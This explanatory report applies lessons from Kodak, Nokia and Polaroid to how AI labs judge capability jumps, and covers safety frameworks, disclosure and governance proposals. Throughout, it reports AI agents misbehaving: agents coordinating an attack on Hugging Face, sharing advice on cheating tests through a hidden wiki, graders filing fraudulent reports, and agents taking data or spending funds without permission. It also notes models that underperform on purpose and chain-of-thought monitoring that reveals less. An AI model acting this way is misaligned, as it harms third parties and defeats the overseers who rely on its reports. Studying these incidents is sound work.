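They also argued that a test can show only a minimum of what a model can do. A model that fails may succeed later with better tools or more training, or it may be underperforming on purpose. To make this explicit, they added words to the labs' own sentences. For example, they changed Google DeepMind's phrase about models that "pose risks" to models that "we assess to pose risks". Without those added words, people can easily forget that they are working from an estimate.

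How much this matters depends on how often a test misses a dangerous model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one new model in ten has a dangerous ability and that the test never flags a safe model. If the test misses 20 per cent of the dangerous models, about 2 per cent of the models that pass will be dangerous. If it misses 60 per cent, about 6 per cent will be. Collman and his co-authors wanted labs to estimate this miss rate, along with the total risk and how much risk they would accept. They found that none of the five frameworks provided for such probabilities.

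They object to the timing of tests in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which called for new tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled or someone made a major breakthrough in algorithms. They point out that this assumes a smaller increase can't produce a dangerous new ability.

Collman and colleagues contrast the labs with NASA, which publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. The comparison is a little unfair, since an engineer can test a valve thousands of times, whereas a lab's estimate of the dangers it has overlooked would be mostly guesswork. They accept this but reply that even a rough guess is useful, because a 20 per cent chance of disaster should lead to different decisions from a 0.2 per cent chance. That is a good answer, though a company under commercial pressure could settle on a conveniently low guess. Collman and colleagues think disaster is very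 likely if anyone builds superintelligence, but their argument about tests doesn't depend on that.

The July attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the point about minimums. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside investigators counted about 700 agents that took part after communicating in ways OpenAI had not approved. A test of a single agent would presumably understate what several hundred can do together.

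### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic had accepted part of the criticism before MIRI's researchers made it. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks", and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold.

Anthropic conceded more when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, admitting that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

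Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in these unclear cases, which suggests that labs do not always interpret doubtful evidence in their own favour.

The same rewrite dropped the company's firmest promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic now distinguishes what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful labs pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if the company has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

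This reasoning may well be correct, but every lab in a close race can use it, so it could justify all of them in continuing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's new risk reports come closer to what MIRI's researchers wanted. In them, Anthropic has to assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it, though it doesn't have to give a probability. GovAI notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

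Labs can also search for problems without deciding in advance which ones to look for. OpenAI has used AI models to look through past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for how models should behave. This method can reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had written a test for, but only once a model is in use and if the misbehaviour annoys the user.

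### Arguments over a crossed threshold

A lab can have a clear rule and still dispute whether it applies. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. OpenAI had said it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

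After the Hugging Face attack, several safety experts thought that OpenAI's models had reached this level, as Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean …*. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought this was the plain reading of the definition, but that it could be disputed because the definition mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and the agents may not have used the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer the question at the time and said it was reviewing the incident. It later reported it had locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training.

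In a similar argument in February, critics had accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework required for a model with a high hacking rating. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it had not shown it could do.

OpenAI may have honestly held its interpretation in February. But when crossing a threshold can stop a company's main product, its staff have a reason to prefer the interpretation that lets work continue. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed policies with such thresholds with METR in 2023 describes their first purpose as making companies hurry to build safeguards. A company can respond to that pressure by building the safeguards faster or by deciding that its model hasn't reached the threshold. Polaroid's managers judged projects in ways that suited their existing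 business, so the second response would not be surprising. There is no documentary evidence that OpenAI's staff reasoned this way.

### Bad news inside a lab

At Nokia, middle managers hid delays from executives, partly because they were afraid of those executives. Something similar could happen at AI labs, since they have tall hierarchies, demanding leaders and strong commercial pressure, although the failures documented at labs so far look rather different.

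OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that an internal team had seen some of the agents' misbehaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July, days before the main attack, were unaware of its significance. This resembles a failure to report upward, but nothing in the account shows that anyone was afraid to report. The team may have regarded what it saw as a curiosity, as happened with many warnings before Pearl Harbor.

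OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so nobody there could have hidden it. The company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly a day later.

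OpenAI conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that this qualification matters, because the signals look clearer now than they did in May. Many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. If they are right, the incidents were partly due to ordinary carelessness about security. Chen blames both the missing controls and the unexpected speed of progress.

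Unlike Nokia, AI labs use AI models to grade the work of other AI models, so the first report of bad behaviour may have to come from software. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case from 6 October in which one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to file fraudulent reports about an evaluation. In another case, a grader did not consistently flag an agent's misconduct. Managers could therefore be misinformed even if every employee were candid.

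Researchers can partly check for this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the chain of thought revealed much less about possible misbehaviour in its Astra model than in the previous one. OpenAI knew about this result and published it, but released Astra anyway. Commercial pressure is an obvious possible explanation, but OpenAI may also have thought its other safeguards were sufficient.

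### Rules for staff who object

Both companies have rules that should make it easier to speak up. At Anthropic, staff can report breaches of the safety policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. At least one possible recipient is an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The board gets an update every quarter. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

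OpenAI introduced a procedure in September that lets any employee flag misconduct by a model. Simple cases are supposed to become public within six business days. Employees who think the company should disclose a case but are overruled can take it to senior leaders. California's SB 53 adds some legal protection for whistleblowers.

These rules formally address Nokia's problem. But Nokia's managers were often afraid of being shouted at or losing influence in the next reorganization, and a ban on retaliation doesn't easily prevent either. Access matters too. In July Anthropic stopped giving the complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 people instead. It wanted to protect sensitive information as the company grew, but the change means fewer people can notice a mistake. Finding out whether staff trust the rules enough to use them would take confidential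 interviews like Vuori and Huy's.

The clearest allegation that employees were pressed to keep quiet concerns what they could tell outsiders. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used an almost abandoned German wiki to exchange advice on cheating in tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the allegation was about executives.

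If those employees are right, the information reached executives, who kept it from getting out, whereas at Nokia the executives didn't know. Where the information stopped makes little difference to a government trying to judge a capability jump.

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. In Europe, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious ones. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines in the European code OpenAI signed don't cover this kind of event.

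### Published misconduct as evidence

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its models. Most happened in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. One agent took 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. Another spent somebody else's cryptocurrency.

The list is evidence against the Nokia pattern. A company whose staff hid every embarrassing fact from their superiors could not have produced it, and OpenAI apparently found several of the cases itself. The company has also become faster at disclosing cases, as it disclosed the one of 6 October within ten days.

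The timing weakens the evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* records that OpenAI announced its new procedure less than two weeks after the Reuters story, having conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand". Under that much scrutiny, a company may publish many minor cases whether or not its employees normally pass on bad news. The published list also can't show what the company missed or decided to leave out.

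Outside investigators have had only a partial view. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study the Hugging Face attack. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and praised OpenAI for providing them. But OpenAI limited the review to about a week of events and a few days in its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that such groups can't push a lab too hard because it decides whether to give them access again.

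Counts of incidents are also a poor way to compare labs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more detail, and its models had probably not behaved seven times as badly as OpenAI's. A lab with no cases on the list may have had no incidents, or may not have looked for them. If regulators or customers assumed that the lab with the most published incidents had the worst record, labs would have a good reason to stop publishing them and employees would have a reason not to report them.

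## Which methods reduce these errors

Kodak, Nokia and Polaroid all noticed the new technology early, so management researchers have mostly looked for ways to improve the later steps: how managers interpret a change, what staff report to them, how a company commits money and how it judges timing. The evidence ranges from randomized experiments to interviews at a single company, and none of it comes from a sudden rise in AI capabilities.

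### Widening a frame

Polaroid's managers classed the digital camera with their other cameras, whose purpose was to sell film. Raffaelli, Glynn and Tushman (2019), in *Frame flexibility*, argue that senior managers can learn to broaden such categories. They recommend finding a description of the business that covers both the old product and the new one, and presenting the new product in a way that appeals to what staff feel about the company and hope it will become.

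Raffaelli and colleagues illustrate the idea with Netflix, whose managers thought of the company as an entertainment subscription service, a description that fitted streaming as well as DVD rental. Blockbuster's managers thought of their company as a chain of video shops, and in 2000 they laughed off Netflix's proposed partnership.

Raffaelli and colleagues offer a theoretical model and propositions for others to test, but they don't show that companies with flexible frames do better. Their Blockbuster example also supports the theory less clearly than it first appears to. They quote a former chief executive who regretted that the company had abandoned its online strategy, so Blockbuster had presumably already stretched its frame, and its trouble was sticking to the decision.

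A broad category can also include too much. Kodak bought a drug company, so its managers probably did not define their business too narrowly. Still, the method takes almost no effort to try. For example, an American official judging a new model from an American lab could ask what Washington would do if a Chinese lab had built it.

### How Nokia's board got managers to talk

The most detailed study of an attempt to improve reporting, Vuori and Huy's *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making* (2022), compares how Nokia made strategy before and after it changed chairmen in 2012. It draws on 121 interviews, including nine with board members and 20 with top managers. Executives recalled that a leading member of the old board controlled discussion with a gavel, and that some influential members told staff not to touch or even mention an iPhone. Executives gave the board polished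 presentations with few hard facts, and the board asked a couple of questions and moved on.

The new chairman, Risto Siilasmaa, and his board set norms for discussion, such as assuming good intentions. When one board member spoke aggressively to an executive, Siilasmaa raised it in private, and the member apologized in front of everyone at the next meeting. Presentations to the board began to include a slide headed "What keeps me up at night", which gave the chief executive a regular place to report bad news.

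The board also kept asking for more options, even ones everybody disliked. One executive admitted that tired managers might have settled for two main alternatives if the board had let them. Consultants and internal teams worked out what each option would bring, and sometimes two firms analysed the same option separately. Executives then had to compare their gut feelings with data. Nokia could have switched its phones to Google's Android, but Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* notes that this would have required huge investments, which Nokia could have funded by, for example, selling its whole network business. An investment bank concluded that the smartphone business, which one executive had thought of as the crown jewels, had a negative value.

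Nokia then sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2013 for $7.2 billion and bought full control of its network joint venture with Siemens for $2.2 billion. Its boards had spent seven years trying to get rid of the network business. The company's market value roughly quadrupled between June 2012 and December 2013.

Much else had changed by then. Nokia had a new chief executive, and its phone sales were so poor that managers would have found the facts hard to deny whatever the tone of their meetings. The people Vuori and Huy interviewed also had reason to credit their own openness for a success. And the new norms governed conversations between executives and the board, whereas in the earlier Nokia study the bad news hadn't passed from middle managers to executives. The later study doesn't show that middle managers became more candid.

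Vuori and Huy think the method works only if the people who set the rules have power over the managers. They cite a workshop at another company, where an outside facilitator presented scenarios to the top team. The chief executive reacted defensively, the facilitator had no authority to insist, and the exercise failed.

### Separate units and how they fail

Even well-informed managers may commit too little to a new technology. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What to Do Against Disruptive Business Models* gives a common reason: managers who see a new business growing at their expense will want to restrain or kill it. Christensen's remedy was to put the new business in a separate organization, and Gilbert's work on newspapers and threat suggested the same.

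O’Reilly and Tushman (2004), in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, studied 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation in 15 business units:

| How the company organized the project | Attempts | Reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate unit tied closely to senior management | 15 | More than 90% |
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Team drawn from several departments | 9 | None |
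| Separate unit without such ties | 4 | None |

Separating a new business from its parent organization seems to do little good without support from senior executives. In 1995 the newspaper USA Today set up its website on a different floor and let its head run it independently. The site grew slowly because the newspaper's managers saw it as a competitor and kept most of the money. In 2000 the publisher kept the site separate but brought its new head into daily meetings with the paper's editor. He also tied executives' bonuses to results across print, web and television.

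But O'Reilly and Tushman note that ordinary departments did as well as separate units when companies meant an innovation to replace an existing product directly. Digital cameras and electric cars are replacements of this kind, so the success rate of more than 90 per cent may not apply to the discontinuities that threaten incumbents most. The projects were also not randomly assigned to structures, and O'Reilly and Tushman counted a project as successful if the company put its lessons to practical use, even without a profitable product.

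Other researchers have found that failure is more common. *Managing the Transition to a Dual Business Model* cites work by Markides and Oyon, who followed 65 companies that tried to add a second business model. Two-thirds failed, though not all of them had used separate units. In Thinkers50's *Markides on Innovation*, Markides adds that only a handful of companies with separate units ran both businesses well. British Airways and KLM failed with their subsidiaries Go and Buzz, while Nintendo and Mercedes succeeded without a separate unit. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Leveraging the Incumbent's Advantage* reports that spin-offs often act faster at first but struggle to last, and that their parent companies then have trouble reintegrating them.

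Volkswagen's software unit, Cariad, is a recent failure. Fortune (2024) reported that it had about 6,500 employees when Volkswagen turned to the American carmaker Rivian for help. According to heise online's *Cariad*, the unit's problems delayed the electric Porsche Macan and Audi Q6 e-tron by two years, and it now mainly maintains existing software and integrates code from partners. Volkswagen disputes this and says the slimmed-down unit will still develop much of its software itself. Although Volkswagen put its programmers in a separate organization, its cars still depended on their work, so software delays held up the cars.

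### Tournaments and premortems

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions and are scored when the answers are known. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues, 2016) describes a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency, in which the organizers randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course in probabilistic reasoning. Over four years, the forecasters who were assigned the course scored 6 to 11 per cent better than those who weren't.

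That is a useful gain for an hour's training, but the questions were about world politics and mostly had answers within a year. AI has been harder to forecast. Superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad scored about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score and a guess of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. A 10 per cent improvement would still leave them at about 0.86. Tournaments may help governments more by keeping a record of each group's accuracy, which officials can check before relying on that group again.

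In a premortem, a method associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. In *The premortem*, Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a swine flu lockdown. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone did. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

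Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and the students' confidence doesn't measure how good the plan was. Klein's often-quoted claim that the technique helps by 30 per cent is similarly limited. It refers to an older study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, and concerns people's ability to identify reasons for an outcome, not to predict whether or when it will happen.

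There is some evidence that premortems help people carrying out real tasks. *Improving Planning* reports that when 52 army cadets, working in teams, used a premortem in field exercises, they committed fewer fouls, fixated less on their first ideas, and took no longer. In a second experiment, 72 people working individually evaluated a plan using either a premortem or a worst-case method, and the number of reasons and solutions they came up with did not differ significantly between the two methods. So perhaps any serious attempt to think about failure would work as well as a premortem.

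The method probably works best on familiar kinds of failure. *Tackling upcoming projects*, an experiment with a related technique, cautions that people may struggle to imagine the obstacles in a project entirely new to them. An AI lab could learn a lot by imagining that someone had stolen one of its models, since companies have long experience of theft. It would learn less by imagining how its safety plan might fail with a model far more capable than any it has seen.

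### Triggers agreed in advance

Labs and governments can also agree beforehand on what they will do if a model reaches a specified test result. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, recommends such "if-then commitments", and the labs' safety frameworks contain many of them. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year and someone who expects none for twenty years can accept the same commitment. These commitments also let a lab decide what to do before it has a finished product that it badly wants to sell.

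But the trigger may measure the wrong thing. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the bill would probably still not have covered R1. The compute threshold in California's later law has had much the same problem with Anthropic's models.

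Winter and Bullock want legislators to leave such definitions to an agency, which can update them without a new law. They admit that this gives unelected officials more power. It also creates more uncertainty for small companies. An earlier version of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and Winter and Bullock think legislators added the cost limit to reassure start-ups.

Even a trigger based on the right measure will produce false alarms. Suppose 10 of 200 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 8 of those 10 and 19 of the 190 safe ones. Only 8 of the 27 alarms, or about 30 per cent, will be real. If every alarm requires a halt to all development, a lab will soon look for ways around the rule. It is more likely to keep a rule that first requires further tests and restricted access, and requires a halt only if the tests confirm the danger.

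Someone outside the lab should probably decide whether the condition has occurred. OpenAI judged its own case in the dispute over its "critical" level for hacking, and an outside judge would have had less to lose from finding that the condition had occurred.

### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Winter and Bullock want governments to evaluate models directly and to help pay for independent evaluators. They also want auditors to check whether a lab's safety policy is adequate and whether the lab follows it. Nokia's experience with consultants suggests that outside advice works when the advisers have little stake in which option wins and the board can make executives listen to them. METR's researchers were similarly independent at OpenAI but could see only what the company allowed. A legal right to inspect would partly remove that limit.

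Labs can reasonably object that giving more people access makes secrets more likely to leak. Auditors the labs hire may also go easy on them to be hired again. Governments could do the audits themselves, but they struggle to recruit, and Winter and Bullock note that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude.

Incident reports can help a government notice problems that nobody thought to test for. Winter and Bullock distinguish rules that make companies publish information from rules that make them send it to an agency. Companies can put more detail in a confidential report to an agency because competitors won't read it. They also have less reason to hide incidents, since they don't have to worry about having the longest public list. But the public can't tell whether the agency did anything with the report.

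Reporting need not be a heavy burden. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department once every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not oppose the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

Employees are another source of warnings, but the law protects some of them better than others. Winter and Bullock note that SB 53, California's current law, protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks when they disclose those risks. Other employees can rely on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking, but a lab could release a very dangerous model without breaking any law. A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report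 specific and substantial dangers to the government, even if no one has broken a law.

All of this depends on someone competent reading the reports. Nobody has yet shown that the reports help officials judge AI better, and an agency with too few experts could miss an important warning among hundreds of trivial ones, as happened before Pearl Harbor.

### Building capacity before regulating

Winter and Bullock's larger proposal, which they call radical optionality, is that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend freely on the ability to regulate it well later. Governments would hire experts, gather information, test models and help labs protect those models from theft. Winter and Bullock argue that AI may transform society within ten years, in ways nobody can foresee in detail. They think a technology with such obvious military uses will eventually need some government oversight.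 Because competent institutions take years to build, they argue, a government that waits for proof will start preparing too late.

They are equally worried about detailed rules that come too early. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping of music, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. An unprepared government may also overreact. The essay appeared in April 2026, and less than two months later the Commerce Department abruptly restricted Anthropic's models. This looks like the kind of clumsy intervention the essay warned about, unless the real motive was political.

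Some critics fear that a government with more power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock take this seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. That supervision offers less protection when the politicians themselves abuse the power, and the essay describes the Trump administration as apparently doing so in its dispute with Anthropic.

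People who think the danger is close object that capacity alone won't stop anyone from building a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty banning advanced AI, for example, has no realistic chance of passing soon, so even its supporters should back capacity-building in the meantime. This is politically sensible, but it won't help if dangerous models arrive before the institutions are built.

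Money doesn't guarantee useful capacity either. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. But an institute that ministers ignore could end up like USA Today's first website, whose good staff couldn't get the rest of the organization to cooperate.

Their argument about cost goes too far. They say governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount" on these measures, because even a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. That reasoning could justify almost any AI programme. A government also needs to know how much harm the measure would prevent.

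### When preparing for a jump pays

Suppose that preparing for a capability jump costs 1, in whatever unit the government likes, and that the jump has a 5 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, preparation will avert a loss of 50. The expected benefit is:

0.05 × 50 = 2.5

This is more than the cost of 1, so the government should prepare, even though the money will turn out to be wasted 19 times out of 20. The answer depends on the probability:

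| Chance of a jump | Expected loss averted | Net gain from preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 4 |

Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 2 per cent, which is the cost divided by the loss averted. The government therefore doesn't need a precise forecast. Experts who disagree over whether the chance is 5 or 20 per cent should both want to prepare. A disagreement over whether it is 1 or 3 per cent matters much more, because the answer determines whether to prepare.

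The quality of the preparation matters as much as the probability. If the plan would avert a loss of only 15, the expected benefit at 5 per cent falls to 0.75, so the government should keep its money or find a better plan.

An uncertain date makes the choice harder. Suppose the 5 per cent chance is spread evenly over five years, and that preparations become obsolete after one year because the models have changed. Full preparation then costs 1 every year to avert an expected loss of 0.5, so it isn't worth buying in any year.

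The government could instead pay 0.1 a year for a small team that watches for warning signs and can complete the preparation, at a cost of 1, when it sees them. Over five years the team costs 0.5. If it gets enough warning of four jumps in five, it averts an expected loss of:

0.05 × 0.8 × 50 = 2

Completing the preparation before a real jump adds only 0.04 to the expected cost, because a jump is unlikely. Each false alarm costs 1, so the government still comes out about 0.46 ahead with one false alarm in the five years, but loses 0.54 with two.

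The small team suits an uncertain date because the government can reverse the decision. If the danger looks smaller after two years, the government can disband the team, having spent 0.2. A carmaker that has built a battery factory for the wrong year can't undo that decision. But the team is useful only if a jump gives some warning. Without warning, the government has to pay for full preparation every year or accept the risk.
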